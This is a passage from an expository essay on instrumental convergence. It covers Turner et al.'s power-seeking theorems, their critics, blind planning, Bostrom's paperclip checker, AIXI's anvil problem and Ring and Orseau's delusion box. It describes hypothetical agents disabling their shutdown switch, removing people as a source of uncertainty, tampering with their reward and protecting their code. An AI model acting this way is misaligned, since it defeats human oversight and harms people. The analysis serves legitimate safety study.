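The factory is one example with one goal. In *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, Turner, Smith and colleagues (2021) proved results about what most goals would favour. Their results cover agents that always follow an optimal policy in Markov decision processes with finitely many states.

They define an agent's power in a state as how well it could do from there, on average, across a range of possible goals:

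POWER(s, γ) = ((1 − γ)/γ) × E[V*(s, γ) − R(s)].

R is a reward function, which gives every state a number, and E is the average over a chosen distribution of reward functions. V*(s, γ) is the total reward the agent would collect from state s onwards if it acted as well as possible. The discount rate γ, between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less, so a reward t steps away counts γᵗ times as much as one now. The formula subtracts R(s) because the agent is already in state s and can't change that. The fraction at the front stops the total from growing without limit as γ approaches 1.

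Suppose each state's reward is a random number between 0 and 1. An agent that has been switched off stays in one state forever, where the average reward is ½, so its power is ½. An agent that can choose between two states and stay in the better one has a power of ⅔, the average of the higher of two such numbers. With ten states to choose from, its power would be 10/11.

Turner and colleagues make claims about "most" goals by shuffling a reward function, so that the same numbers go to different states. An agent that cares only about its average reward over an endless future might have 1,001 states it can settle in, one of which is being switched off. If all the rewards are different, being switched off gets the highest reward in only one of every 1,001 shuffles, and the agent does best by avoiding it in the other 1,000.

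Their main theorem generalises this. If an agent could reach two separate sets of long-run futures, and the larger contains a copy of the smaller with the states relabelled, then at least as many shuffles make it optimal to end up in the larger set as in the smaller. Such agents therefore tend to avoid shutdown, because it is a single state with no way out. In Pac-Man, a player about to meet a ghost can reach one "game over" screen by dying and thousands of different futures by turning away. Most reward functions therefore favour turning away, including ones unrelated to the game's score.

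These proofs concern agents that see the state at every step, and Turner and colleagues leave partly hidden worlds for future work. But the theorem applies unchanged to a blind agent if the world is deterministic and the agent knows the starting state, because each policy then has a matching plan that visits the same states and collects the same rewards. The plan may never end, but the agent can still store it. In a world with finitely many states, an agent following a fixed rule eventually returns to an earlier state and repeats itself from there, so the plan consists of an opening sequence followed by a loop.

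This is consistent with the backup example, in which an all-knowing agent had no use for spare options, because the uncertainty in the theorem belongs to whoever is trying to predict the agent. The agent knows its own goal and heads for the future it likes best. A traveller with a ticket to Leeds doesn't care that trains also leave the station for York, but a detective who doesn't know the traveller's destination should still watch the station, because so many journeys start there. Staying switched on is likewise a means to the future the agent prefers, and more of the futures it might prefer require it to stay on.

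The theorem covers only part of the paperclip story. It shows where these agents tend to end up but not how they get there, and Turner and colleagues describe an environment in which seeking power is a detour for most goals. They conjecture, but do not prove, that optimal agents would also accumulate resources at other agents' expense. The theorem also assumes an endless future, with no last day on which melting would be worthwhile, so it does not apply to the factory agent's last act.

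### What the critics dispute

Gallow's draft has since become the paper *Instrumental Divergence*. In it, Gallow imagines a superintelligence with randomly chosen desires and shows that, for any two complete plans, those desires are as likely to favour the first as the second. Gallow did find a bias towards leaving less to chance, but it disappears in a deterministic world, where no plan leaves anything to chance. Another bias, towards having more choices later, survives because more plans pass through a step that leads to many choices.

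Whether that helps the paperclip argument depends on whether the desires can be about the steps themselves or only about the end result. Suppose an agent can start with step A or step B, and ten complete plans follow from each. The plans that start with A lead to ten different end results, while those that start with B lead to only two. If the agent might care about anything, including the steps, it could prefer any of twenty histories, and it is equally likely to start with A or B. If it cares only about the end result, it could prefer any of twelve, ten of which require A, so the chance that it starts with A is five in six.

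Gallow prefers the first way of counting, since a real agent could care about what it does along the way. A machine that values calculating digits of pi might not want to stop to collect more atoms. This is a fair point about an agent whose desires we don't know, but the paperclip maximiser cares only about how many paperclips there are, so the second way is right for it.

Tarsney describes power as the range of lotteries an agent can choose between, where a lottery gives each outcome a probability. Tarsney's strongest result is that any agent with preferences at all would choose an option that extends this range in every direction, as extra money might, over a narrower one. This result does not apply in a deterministic world, because even the narrower option lets the agent bring about at least one outcome for certain, and no other option can improve on certainty in that direction. A weaker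 result still holds there, namely that an agent with random preferences is more likely to choose an option that offers everything another does and something more.

The deterministic world also removes Tarsney's main reservation, that we often can't say which of two options gives more power. Tarsney compares the power to rule out any one outcome with the power to make any one outcome more likely. An agent happy with nearly everything would want the first, and an agent that is hard to please would want the second. Both powers involve chance. But if the agent can bring about any outcome within its reach with certainty, we can rank its options by counting those outcomes, and an agent with random preferences is more likely to choose the option with the higher count.

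But an argument from counting outcomes depends on which outcomes are listed. Thorstad exploits this by replacing the single shutdown state with "Dreamland", a huge network of states that the agent can move around in but never leave, doing something harmless in each, such as counting sheep. If Dreamland is big enough, the theorem implies that most goals favour going in. Thorstad argues that either response is awkward for Turner and colleagues. If they accept the result, there is an easy way to make such agents safe. If they reply that a sensible agent would see all those states as much the same, they can no longer argue from the number of states to the avoidance of shutdown.

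Thorstad also objects that avoiding shutdown falls far short of disempowering humanity. In the factory, preventing shutdown takes one day and might involve nothing worse than locking a door. Showing that this leads to catastrophe requires a further argument about what the agent can use for its goal, and Turner and colleagues offer only their conjecture about resources.

Thorstad's last criticism is that an agent acts on its own values, not on shuffled versions of them. Someone who would rather help an old lady across the road than rob her is not lucky to have avoided the opposite preference, even though swapping the values assigned to the two acts would produce it. Similarly, an AI that learned to accept shutdown in training need not have come close to resisting it. This is a strong objection to using the theorem to predict how trained systems will behave, because training does not assign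 rewards at random.

This does not affect the factory agent, because we know its goal. The agent would not choose Dreamland, since counting sheep makes no paperclips. It disables the switch because its best plan makes 2,300 clips if it does so and 900 if it leaves the switch alone. It would disable the switch even if every other possible goal favoured leaving it alone.

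## A planner that cannot look and is unsure

The factory agent lost nothing by being blind, because its model already contained everything it could have learned by looking. Suppose another agent wants ore for its paperclips and knows only that the ore is in one of two mines, north or south, with equal chance. It has time to dig only one. The right mine yields 1,000 clips and the wrong one yields none. A blind agent can only guess, so it makes 500 clips on average. An agent that can survey the mines first always digs the right one. If the survey reduces its output by 50 clips, it still makes 950.

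### What a look is worth

The value of information here is 1,000 − 500 = 500 clips, so the agent should get the survey if it has to give up fewer than 500 clips for it. An agent already 96 per cent sure of the north mine would expect 960 clips without a survey, so the survey is worth only 40 clips to it, and it should not give up 50.

The statistician I. J. Good proved in 1967 that free information never has negative value. Torsell (2024) goes through the proof in *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence* and finds forerunners in Leonard Savage's 1954 book on statistics, a 1931 paper by the Polish logician Janina Hosiasson and an unpublished note by Frank Ramsey. The proof is easiest to follow with a survey that points to the right mine only 80 per cent of the time. Each figure below is the amount one combination adds to the average number of clips.

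| | Survey points north | Survey points south | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dig north | 400 | 100 | 500 |
| Dig south | 100 | 400 | 500 |

A blind agent has to choose a whole row, so it gets 500. An agent that sees the survey can choose the higher figure in each column, so it gets 800. Taking the best figure in every column can never give less than the best single row. Good's proof is this observation in general form:

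Σₖ maxⱼ f(j, k) ≥ maxⱼ Σₖ f(j, k),

where f(j, k) is what act j adds to the average when the observation has result k. The two sides are equal only if some act is best whatever the result. An agent 90 per cent sure of the north mine would dig there even if the cheap survey pointed south, because the chance of ore in the south would still be only about 31 per cent. This survey is therefore worth nothing to it.

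The guarantee holds on average, by the agent's own probabilities, so a survey that is wrong one time in five will still send some agents away from the right mine. The proof assumes that looking takes practically no time or resources and that the facts don't depend on what the agent does, so it would not cover a camera that alarmed the owner into switching the agent off. The guarantee also doesn't extend to agents with imprecise probabilities, such as "somewhere between 30 and 60 per cent", at least on the plausible decision theories that *Can free evidence be bad?* considers.

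Being unable to look can make an agent act against people who meant it no harm. In the factory example, the agent now thinks there is a probability q that the owner will switch it off at the end of day 5, and that otherwise the owner will leave it alone. If the agent spends a day preventing the switch-off, it makes 2,300 clips either way. If it doesn't, it makes 900 clips if the owner comes and 2,600 if not. A blind agent therefore expects to make more clips by disabling the switch whenever q is above 3/17, or about 18 per cent. At q = ½ it always disables the switch, though half the time the owner was never going to touch it. An agent that could find out in time would disable the switch only when the owner was coming. Below 18 per cent, the blind agent interferes less often than the one that can look, because it leaves the switch alone and the owner sometimes succeeds in turning it off.

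Uncertainty also makes insurance useful to the blind agent, though it was not useful to the all-knowing one. But the insurance has to work automatically, like a backup machine that starts by itself. Keeping a choice open doesn't help the blind agent, because it will never learn which option to choose.

### A limit on what looking can add

Control theorists have a different way to measure what an observation can do. They start from entropy, which measures disorder or uncertainty in bits:

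H = −Σ p log₂ p,

where the sum runs over the possible states and p is the probability of each. A system equally likely to be in either of two states has an entropy of one bit, and with eight equally likely states it has three. Touchette and Lloyd, in *Information-Theoretic Limits of Control*, proved that

ΔH(closed) ≤ ΔH(open) + I.

The left side is the entropy that a controller can remove from a system if it looks first. ΔH(open) is the most it can remove without looking, and I is the number of bits it gains about the system's state by looking. Each bit of information therefore lets the controller remove at most one extra bit of entropy.

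Their simplest example amounts to a switch that is up or down with equal chance, and a controller that can only leave it or flip it. A blind controller cannot reduce the uncertainty, since the switch is just as likely to be up after a flip as before. A controller that sees the switch can flip it whenever it is up, so the switch always ends down. This controller gains one bit of information and removes one bit of entropy. If it reads the switch correctly only 80 per cent of the time, it gains about 0.28 bits. The switch then ends down 80 per cent of the time, and its entropy falls from 1 bit to about 0.72, so the controller again removes exactly as much as it learned.

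If the controller could push the switch down, it would need no information, because a push leaves the switch down whichever position it started in, while a flip leaves the two cases different. The push removes entropy from the switch, and Touchette and Lloyd point out that when a blind controller does this to a system, at least as much entropy must appear in the controller and its surroundings, usually as heat.

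A longer paper, *Information-theoretic approach to the study of control systems*, explains that ΔH(open) has to be the best a blind controller could do from any starting probabilities, not only the actual ones. After a look, one of the controller's actions can remove more disorder than it would have before. *Information-theoretic formulation of dynamical systems* (2021) reports that other researchers later extended the analysis from entropy to a wider class of cost functions.

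The limit restricts a blind planner most when the system is chaotic, meaning that small differences grow quickly. Suppose that without new information, a controller's uncertainty about a position doubles at every step, whatever actions it takes. It must gain at least one bit per step to stop the uncertainty growing. A blind planner that starts out knowing the position to one part in a million would lose track of it completely after about 20 steps. Knowing the position a thousand times more accurately at the start would add only about ten steps. A better world model therefore helps a blind agent much less in a chaotic world than in the factory.

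### One bit and a locked door

Removing disorder is not the same as making paperclips. In the mine example, the survey supplies one bit, which is worth 500 clips, or half a billion if the right mine yields a billion. John Wentworth, an AI alignment researcher who writes on LessWrong, asked whether each bit observed still adds a fixed amount to what a planner can achieve.

*Measuring Optimization Power* measures achievement by how unlikely a random choice would be to turn out at least as well. An outcome that only one random choice in 1,024 would match or beat represents ten bits of optimisation. Wentworth used a related measure, roughly the number of bits of an arbitrary message that an agent could write into the outcome, and conjectured that observing n more bits would add at most n bits of optimisation.

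A password example shows that the conjecture is false. Suppose an agent can write a million bits into the world only if it also enters a random 50-bit password, and otherwise the outcome is all zeros. A blind agent guesses the password correctly about once in 10¹⁵ attempts, so on average it writes about a billionth of a bit. An agent that has seen the password writes all million bits, far more than the 50 it observed.

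The password can be as short as one bit. A blind agent then guesses it right half the time, so on average it gets about half of its message through. An agent that sees the bit gets the whole message through, and the message can be as long as we like. dr s (2023), in *One bit of observation can unlock many of optimization*, therefore answered "arbitrarily many" to Wentworth's question of how many bits of optimisation one observed bit can unlock. Wentworth had come to expect that one bit could at most roughly double an agent's optimisation. The leave-or-flip switch shows that this can't be exactly right, because there one observed bit raises optimisation from zero bits to one.

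All of this is consistent with Touchette and Lloyd. A blind agent that enters the wrong password gets a row of zeros, which is perfectly orderly. The correct password lets it choose which orderly outcome to have, but entropy does not measure which one it chooses.

How many paperclips a blind agent makes depends heavily on how many unknown facts its plan has to get right. The agent can guess the answer to a yes-or-no question and act as if the guess were right. Because the number of clips can't be negative, the better of the two guesses will get it, on average, at least half as many clips as an agent that knew the answer. With k questions, it gets at least 1/2ᵏ as many. The two mines are the worst case for k = 1. If a plan fails unless ten such guesses are all right, a blind agent may make about one clip for every thousand that a sighted agent makes. With forty guesses, it may make about one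 for every trillion.

People who discussed Wentworth's question disagreed about how much the real world resembles a lock. One thought that a world full of locks would be a world with magic, where the right gesture had enormous effects. Another replied that knowing which catalyst to use in the Haber process, which makes ammonia for fertiliser, takes very few bits and produces a lot of food. The answer was that which catalyst works depends on the laws of chemistry, while a chemist also has to know what is in the tank. A builder can put the laws into a blind agent's world model once, but the contents of the tank change, so the agent has to predict them, control them or do without them.

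### How hard it is to plan blind

A blind agent also has to find its plan, and uncertainty makes this much harder. When an agent can see the whole state at every step, a computer can find the best policy fairly quickly by working backwards, as we did for the factory. Papadimitriou and Tsitsiklis (1987), in *The Complexity of Markov Decision Processes*, proved that the problem is NP-complete if the agent sees nothing. Anyone can quickly check a proposed solution to an NP-complete problem, but no known method finds one quickly in every case. *On the complexity of partially observed Markov decision processes* shows that finding even a very weak approximation to the best blind plan is NP-hard, meaning at least as hard as any NP-complete problem.

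Papadimitriou and Tsitsiklis found that planning is probably even harder for an agent that sees a little than for a blind one. A blind plan for 100 steps is a list of 100 actions. If the agent receives one yes-or-no signal at each step, a full policy has to cover about 2¹⁰⁰ possible histories of signals. The agent could ignore the signals and do as well as a blind one, but working out how best to use them is harder.

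These results assume a limit on the plan's length. Madani, Hanks and Condon (2003), in *On the undecidability of probabilistic planning and related stochastic optimization problems*, proved that without such a limit, no program can decide in every case whether a plan exists whose chance of success reaches a given level. Rintanen (2004), in *Complexity of Planning with Partial Observability*, explains why this holds for blind plans. A longer plan might always have a slightly better chance than the ones tried so far, so there is no general point at which the search can safely stop.

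If the plan has to be certain to succeed, a program can decide whether one exists, because it only needs to track which states are possible, not how probable they are. The search can still be enormous. Ten yes-or-no facts about the world allow 1,024 states, but there are about 10³⁰⁸ different sets of states that the agent might have to consider possible.

A proof of this kind applies however intelligent the machine is. Yudkowsky defines a paperclip maximiser as something that always outputs the action it believes best. If "believes" means that it has worked the answer out, then in some worlds no blind machine could meet this definition. But the proofs are about the hardest cases and the best plans. In many ordinary problems good blind plans are easy to find, and an agent that carried out the best plan it had found could still be very dangerous.

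### Machines that work without looking

Factories often need parts to arrive facing the same way, but the machines that produce the parts drop them in a heap. A common solution is the vibratory bowl feeder, which shakes the parts up a spiral track. Pins and gaps along the track knock every part facing the wrong way back into the bowl for another pass. In *Orienting Polygonal Parts without Sensors*, Goldberg describes designing these tracks as a "black art" that specialists practise by trial and error, with no guarantee that a suitable track exists for every part.

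Goldberg replaced the track with a program. A gripper with two parallel jaws squeezes a flat part, opens, turns to another angle and squeezes again. If the part is a rectangle at an unknown angle, the first squeeze turns it until one pair of its sides lies flat against the jaws. These could be the long sides or the short ones. The gripper then opens, turns 45 degrees and squeezes again. From either position, the rectangle turns until its long sides lie against the jaws. It may still be turned end for end, but this makes no difference with a rectangle.

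Goldberg proved that some sequence of squeezes will do this for any part with a polygonal outline, apart from ambiguities of that kind, and gave an algorithm that finds the shortest sequence. According to LaValle's *Squeezing parts* (2020), this works because a squeeze never increases the uncertainty about the part's angle and usually reduces it. The proof assumes that the part's shape is known, that the jaws have no friction, and that the part is already between them. The method needs no sensor because a squeeze, like pushing the switch down, takes many starting positions to one result.

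The same trick can work for a robot that does not know where it is. In an empty square room, it can drive north long enough to be sure of hitting a wall, then west long enough to be sure of reaching the north-west corner. Goldberg notes that some problems have no such plan, because a robot can be so unsure of its starting point that no sequence of actions is certain to work.

Erdmann and Mason (1988), in *An Exploration of Sensorless Manipulation*, dropped an object into a tray and had a robot tilt the tray, so that the object slid along the walls and into the corners. For some objects, a planner could find a series of tilts that left only one possible orientation. These plans sometimes worked on a real robot. Erdmann and Mason observed that such plans use "mechanical decisions in place of environmental inquiries". The planner doesn't have to know where the object was heading, because a wall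 stops it anyway.

The tilts hardly need planning. In *Sensorless Pose Determination Using Randomized Action Sequences*, Mannam, Volkov and colleagues (2019) simulated an L-shaped key in a tray and tried 43 random sequences of 50 tilts, each from 10,000 starting positions. In 29 of the 43, every run ended with the key in the same small range of positions and angles. The best random sequence took eight tilts, while Erdmann and Mason's planned sequence took five. Success depended on a predictable tray. When the friction varied slightly from place to place, the best sequence still worked on 10 of 13 simulated trays, but it failed on all seven trays with more variation. A test with a real robot gave noisier results that showed the same trend.

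### Would a blind agent flatten what it cannot see?

A blind agent may have a reason of its own to destroy things if it does best with actions that have the same result whatever the starting state. This is an inference from the work on control and on sensorless robots, and nobody has proved it in general.

Suppose an agent wants to build a paperclip factory on a site with roads, pipes and buildings. It knows the site has one of ten layouts, all equally likely. A factory designed for the actual layout would make 1,000 clips, and one designed for any other would make none. Levelling the site first would reduce output by 300 clips, but a standard factory would then always work. An agent that could survey the site, which would reduce output by 50 clips, would build around what was there and make 950. An agent that couldn't survey it would make 100 on average by guessing and 700 by levelling,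 so it would level the site.

The calculation is the same if the ten possibilities are things the people on the site might do. People are hard to predict, and a blind agent can't watch them and adjust. It could have reason to remove them even if they were probably harmless, because its plan also has to work if they aren't. In the usual argument, people are resources and potential threats. Here they are also a source of uncertainty, which matters more to an agent that cannot look. Engineers do something similar on a small scale when they clear the workspace of a factory robot that has no sensors and keep its layout fixed.

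But levelling is only one way to deal with uncertainty. The agent could put its factory on a bare asteroid, where there is less to be unsure about, or build a device that looks and reacts, as the Game of Life program did. It would choose levelling only if that took fewer resources than these alternatives. It would also need strong enough actuators and a reliable model of how the levelling would go, since it couldn't check whether anything had survived. Levelling can also destroy what the agent needs. If it blasted both mines flat, it would know exactly what they looked like afterwards, but it might have buried the ore.

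### A million paperclips and no more

An agent with unreliable senses is in a different position from one with none. In chapter 8 of *Superintelligence*, Bostrom returns to the agent that keeps checking its count, this time with a goal of exactly one million paperclips. He argues that it could never be sure it had succeeded, because it may always see some chance that it hallucinated making them or that its memories are false. It would then expect to do better by checking again than by stopping, and it would keep building whatever helped it check. *Superintelligence 12*, a reading-group summary of the chapter, gives the same example with ten paperclips.

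Suppose the AI is 99 per cent sure that its count is right, and each recount would catch a mistake nine times out of ten. One clean recount cuts the chance of a mistake from 1 in 100 to about 1 in 1,000. After ten independent clean recounts, the chance is about one in a trillion. It never reaches zero, so another recount always has some value. Nothing in the AI's goal counts against using land, steel or electricity, so any gain, however small, justifies using more of them.

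Only some steps of this argument depend on senses. A blind AI could not recount its clips itself, although it could build machines to do so. If its goal were *at least* a million clips, it would not have to count. Suppose its machine fails on one attempt in a hundred, at random. About 1,010,000 attempts would give it roughly an even chance of reaching a million, and another 600 would cut the chance of falling short to less than one in a million. Making more would always improve its chances slightly, so uncertainty alone is enough to keep the AI running. A goal of exactly a million would require some way to check the count.

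The argument also depends on checks that can still reveal something new. If the AI's camera would show a million clips whatever was in the warehouse, the AI would learn no more from looking a thousand times than from looking once, and its doubt would remain. To reduce that doubt, it would need a different kind of evidence, such as a second camera, a set of scales or a separate computer to go over its memories. Doubts about its senses therefore give the AI a reason to acquire better ones, which makes Bostrom's picture of endless building more plausible than one of endless counting.

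A small penalty for effort would end the process. If each recount reduced the AI's score by one millionth of the value of success, it would do four and stop, because the benefit of a fifth would be slightly smaller than the penalty. It would also stop if its goal required only a 99.9 per cent chance of success. The danger in the million-paperclip case comes from combining fallible senses with a goal for which only certainty about the count matters.

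### Why an agent would want better senses

Arbital's *Convergent instrumental strategies* lists gaining evidence, increasing one's "sensory bandwidth" and performing experiments among the things that agents with very different goals would probably do. As in Good's proof, different beliefs about the world call for different plans, so an agent gains by finding out which belief is right. Like the proof, the list makes an exception for evidence that has no bearing on which plan is best. A paperclip maximiser would have no interest in the colour of the mine's gate unless the colour was evidence about the ore.

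In the mine example, this reason is strong enough that an initially blind agent would give up as many as 500 clips for a perfect survey. But a survey team at the mine helps only if its report can reach the agent before the agent chooses. If no report can get in, the agent has to send out something that will read the survey and dig by itself.

An agent without an input channel can still examine itself. Arbital suggests that an AI shut in a box could inspect its own code and program state to infer what kind of world would probably contain such a program and what its keepers were probably like. Its builders may have given it far more information than they intended.

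## AIXI, an agent with senses but no place in its world

AIXI is a mathematical ideal of a learning agent, which the computer scientist Marcus Hutter introduced in *A Theory of Universal Artificial Intelligence based on Algorithmic Complexity* (2000). Engineers could give it any senses they liked, but it could not treat itself as part of its world, as an AI does when it studies its own code to work out what sort of world it is in. AIXI starts out knowing nothing about its world and learns everything from its input, but nothing it learns about can be the thing that chooses its actions. The Game of Life computer is nearly the opposite, since it receives no input but has a description of its world that includes itself.

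### One line of mathematics

AIXI works in cycles. In cycle k it takes an action aₖ, such as moving a limb. It then receives an observation oₖ, such as a camera image, and a reward rₖ, which is a number. A chess player's reward might be +1 for a win, −1 for a loss and 0 at all other times. Hutter (2012), in *One Decade of Universal Artificial Intelligence*, gives the rule for choosing actions in one line:

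aₖ = argmax(aₖ) Σ(oₖrₖ) … max(aₘ) Σ(oₘrₘ) [rₖ + … + rₘ] Σ(q) 2^(−ℓ(q))

The brackets after each max and Σ show what it ranges over, and argmax gives the action with the highest value. The last sum covers every program q for which U(q, a₁…aₘ) = o₁r₁…oₘrₘ. Here U is a universal computer, which can run any program, not a utility function.

The formula is easiest to read from the right, where each q is a guess about how the world works, written as a program. The computer U runs q on a list of actions and prints the observations and rewards that would follow. AIXI learns by discarding any program whose output conflicts with anything it has perceived so far.

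Each guess is a program q with weight 2^(−ℓ(q)), where ℓ(q) is the program's length in bits. Each extra bit halves the weight, so a program ten bits longer than another gets 1/1,024 of its weight. This is a mathematical version of Ockham's razor, the advice to prefer simpler explanations.

The square brackets contain the total reward from now until the last cycle, m. The alternating max and Σ signs represent AIXI looking ahead, as a chess program does. AIXI assumes it will make the best choice at each of its turns, and averages over everything the world might send back in between.

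No computer can carry out this calculation exactly, though one could get closer and closer to the answer. An approximation learned to play tic-tac-toe, Pac-Man and a simple form of poker without being given the rules.

### Two machines and two tapes

Hutter pictures the agent and its environment as two Turing machines, simple theoretical computers that read and write symbols on tapes. Each machine's output tape is the other's input tape. *Bridge Collapse* (Bensinger, 2014) names the agent Alice and the environment Everett, and gives Alice four equally likely guesses about Everett: he always sends 0, always sends 1, copies what she sends, or sends the opposite. If Alice sends 1 and gets 1 back, only "always 1" and "copies" remain, at 50 per cent each. If she likes receiving 1s, she will go on sending 1 forever and never find out which guess is true, because the answer would not change what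 she does.

Alice and Everett can affect each other only by passing symbols. Bensinger uses the term "Cartesian" for an agent that can picture itself only in this way. The term refers to René Descartes, who held that minds and bodies interact but can exist apart. A Cartesian agent is outside its world and interacts with it only through fixed inputs and outputs.

AIXI's formula has this separation built in. The actions a₁ to aₘ enter the computer U from outside. A program q may describe a room and every wire of a computer in it, but q doesn't have to produce the actions, so nothing in the room is their source. The formula also takes a maximum over actions in every cycle up to m, so AIXI still picks the best action in the calculation even after the computer in the room has melted. A more detailed program couldn't describe AIXI exactly either, because q must be something a computer can run,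 and no computer can run AIXI's own calculation.

AIXI can still have a body in the everyday sense. Hutter imagines it running a humanoid robot like Honda's ASIMO, with a camera, a microphone and motors in its limbs. Its reward would depend partly on its battery level and the condition of its body, and partly on its teachers. AIXI would treat the robot much as a video game player treats a character on the screen. Wyeth and Hutter (2025) use the same comparison in *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, where the player watches the screen and presses buttons but doesn't believe that the game is simulating them.

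### The anvil

In *The Problem with AIXI*, a follow-up to *Bridge Collapse*, Bensinger (2014) imagines that somebody builds AIXI on an impossibly powerful computer and rewards it for scientific exploration. It does so well that its builders let it design its own experiments. In one, it drops an anvil on its own head. Yudkowsky calls this the anvil problem.

*Bridge Collapse* describes the mistake using Cai, a simple agent whose experiences are all colours. If Cai is a Cartesian, it predicts only which colours come next, so it may expect the colours to continue after an anvil has flattened its brain. A volcano would raise the same difficulty because, as Bensinger points out, it harms an agent by destroying it, not by sending it bad signals. A Cartesian would also fail to understand a pill that erased its memories, because the pill changes the agent without going through the input tape.

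AIXI would have trouble learning that an anvil could destroy its computer, because all its evidence so far comes from times when the computer was working. Suppose one program predicts that the camera images will carry on as usual after the anvil lands, while another predicts that they will go black and that there will never be any reward again. Both fit the past equally well, but if the second program needs 20 extra bits to describe the change, it has about a millionth of the weight of the first. Bensinger makes this argument about programs that halt. A halt instruction takes extra bits, and AIXI has never experienced anything that would favour including one.

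### What the specialists replied

Three AIXI specialists commented on these criticisms, and Bensinger posted their replies without names. One saw no real difference between having no more observations and seeing only black forever, with the worst possible reward. AIXI can consider that future and learn to avoid it. Another pointed out that the formula already includes programs that halt or stop printing, which can be read as a belief in death. On this reading, AIXI initially gives death at time t a probability of about 2^(−K(t)), where K(t) is the length of the shortest program that prints t. The specialist thought that suitable experience could bring this probability arbitrarily close to 1, but had no proof.

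The first specialist also argued that any learner, including a human, may drop an anvil on itself before learning that this is bad. AIXI's teachers could keep it away from dangerous objects and give it very low rewards for approaching them, as parents do by scolding. V_V, a commenter on *Bridge Collapse*, thought Bensinger had conflated two problems. The first, learning safely when some mistakes are permanent, is hard for every agent. The second, allowing for actions that modify the agent itself, seemed easier to V_V, who noted that people start out intuitively believing that the mind is separate from the body and later learn that drugs and injuries affect their thinking. People do have an advantage, since pain warns them of damage before they understand it. AIXI's builders would have to include something like pain in its reward.

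The specialists' best reply is that AIXI can learn from changes to its chip. Suppose that after cycle 718, choosing action 1 has the effect that action 2 used to have, so AIXI chooses to stretch out its left arm and sees the right one move. This is a new fact about how the world responds to its choices, and some program q contains it. Engineers could therefore tamper with the chip harmlessly and let AIXI work out that an anvil would do permanent damage. AIXI would then have a reason to protect the chip, just as someone who believes that an immaterial soul steers their body has a reason to wear a helmet. It would still not believe that the chip was making its choices, only that damage to the chip stopped them from having their usual effects.

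The accident with the anvil is therefore not inevitable, but AIXI has to learn from experience to protect its computer, while an agent that modelled itself as running on that computer could infer the danger from physics. Self-improvement is a bigger difficulty. AIXI itself has unlimited computing power and needs no upgrade. A real approximation would benefit from a faster chip, but a Cartesian one would have trouble inferring this. Adele_L, another commenter on *Bridge Collapse*, imagined such a machine looking for more computing power, finding a powerful computer nearby and reprogramming it, which would destroy the machine because the computer was its own. Adele_L thought that this blind spot might act as a fuse in an overambitious AI. Bensinger doubted that it would be much use as a safeguard. He expected Cartesian designs to fail before they became generally intelligent, while someone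 else built a dangerous AI by messier methods.

### What Wyeth and Hutter could prove

Critics and defenders had mostly argued about these failures without proofs. Wyeth and Hutter tested the most direct way of bringing AIXI's actions into its world. In ordinary AIXI, each program receives the actions from outside. In their "joint AIXI", the programs predict actions and inputs as a single sequence, so the same rules explain both. Researchers had usually assumed that this would fail, but nobody seems to have analysed it in detail before.

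The test is one of Alice's four guesses, a world that sends back whatever bit the agent has just sent. Ordinary AIXI can learn this rule whatever actions it takes. Wyeth and Hutter proved that for some sequences of actions, joint AIXI never reliably learns it, and the probability it gives to the whole sequence of correct inputs shrinks towards zero. But no program can generate such a sequence of actions, and the proof assumes that an adversary picks them. Wyeth and Hutter do not know whether joint AIXI would ever choose such a sequence itself, so it might still do well in practice.

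They also found a partial remedy. Joint AIXI's probabilities for the next symbol add up to less than 1 because some programs stop printing. Scaling them up to total 1 lets joint AIXI learn to predict any deterministic world that keeps sending input, even against an adversary. Whether this works when the world is partly random is an open problem. The specialist read the missing probability as a belief in death, so removing it leaves the agent certain that there will always be another symbol.

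*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) uses joint AIXI to illustrate what goes wrong, not to propose a working agent. It also describes a failure that involves no physical damage. In a prisoner's dilemma against a twin, two players who reason the same way each choose whether to cooperate. An agent that considers itself separate from its environment treats the twin's choice as independent of its own, though the two choices will almost certainly match.

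Critics are therefore right that AIXI cannot represent itself as a computer in its world, which follows from its definition. No one has yet proved that it would destroy itself as a result.

### The delusion box

AIXI receives its reward as part of its input, which it may be able to tamper with by acting on the world. According to the wiki entry *Delusion Box*, Yudkowsky argued early on that AIXI would find ways to control its reward channel. Hutter thought AIXI would probably not "take drugs" in this way, because doing so would kill it and it would therefore collect little reward in the long run. In *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents* (2011), Ring and Orseau considered what happens when tampering does not harm the agent.

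Ring and Orseau's delusion box is an imaginary device between the world and the agent's sensors. The world produces an observation, the box applies a rule to it, and the agent receives the result. At first the rule changes nothing, but the agent can rewrite it as part of any action. They asked what four agents modelled on AIXI would do with the box, then asked again after putting each agent's code into the environment, where other things could change it. Most of their conclusions rest on informal arguments, not full proofs.

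| Agent | What it tries to get | With a delusion box | If its code is also at risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement-learning | High reward | Sets its reward to the maximum | Behaves like an agent whose only goal is to survive |
| Goal-seeking | Observations that meet a goal, as soon as possible | Fakes the observations | May make itself safe and then use the box, or may pursue the goal in the world |
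| Prediction-seeking | Correct predictions of its input | Feeds itself a predictable sequence | Behaves much like a survival agent, but the box leaves it blind to danger |
| Knowledge-seeking | Information about its environment | Does not keep using the box | Protects itself so that it can go on learning |

The reinforcement-learning agent, of which AIXI is an example, does not have to be certain that the box exists. If its reward per step lies between 0 and 1 and it expects an average of r without the box, it will use the box at the latest when its probability that there is one exceeds

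1/(2 − r).

At an average reward of ½, this is two thirds. An agent that already expects an average reward of 0.9 may wait until it is 91 per cent sure, because it has less to gain.

Ring and Orseau define the goal-seeking agent's goal by what it observes, though this agent sounds more like a paperclip maximiser. Its score halves with every step it takes to reach the goal. If meeting the goal honestly takes ten steps and faking the evidence takes three, faking scores 2⁷ = 128 times as much, so a chance of just under 1 per cent that the box exists is enough to make the agent try it.

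The knowledge-seeking agent behaves differently because the box can show it only what the agent itself has put there. To learn more, it has to let signals from the world through. Ring and Orseau conclude that this agent may be the best basis for a general AI, since it alone does what its designers intended. That doesn't make it safe, because it has an interest in every part of its environment, which would include the people in it, and a reason to stay alive.

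An agent that uses the delusion box has a reason to protect its code when that code is at risk. In Ring and Orseau's example, the reinforcement-learning agent either keeps its own code or turns into a "simpleton" that receives no reward. With the box, it gets the maximum reward at every step for as long as its code is intact, so it maximises reward by preserving its code. This agent can fake its reward and still see threats, but the goal-seeking and prediction-seeking agents have to replace their observations, which prevents them from seeing threats. Ring and Orseau therefore suggest that a goal-seeking agent might first find a safe state, by hiding, eliminating threats or negotiating, and only then use the box.

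### The board and the picture of the board

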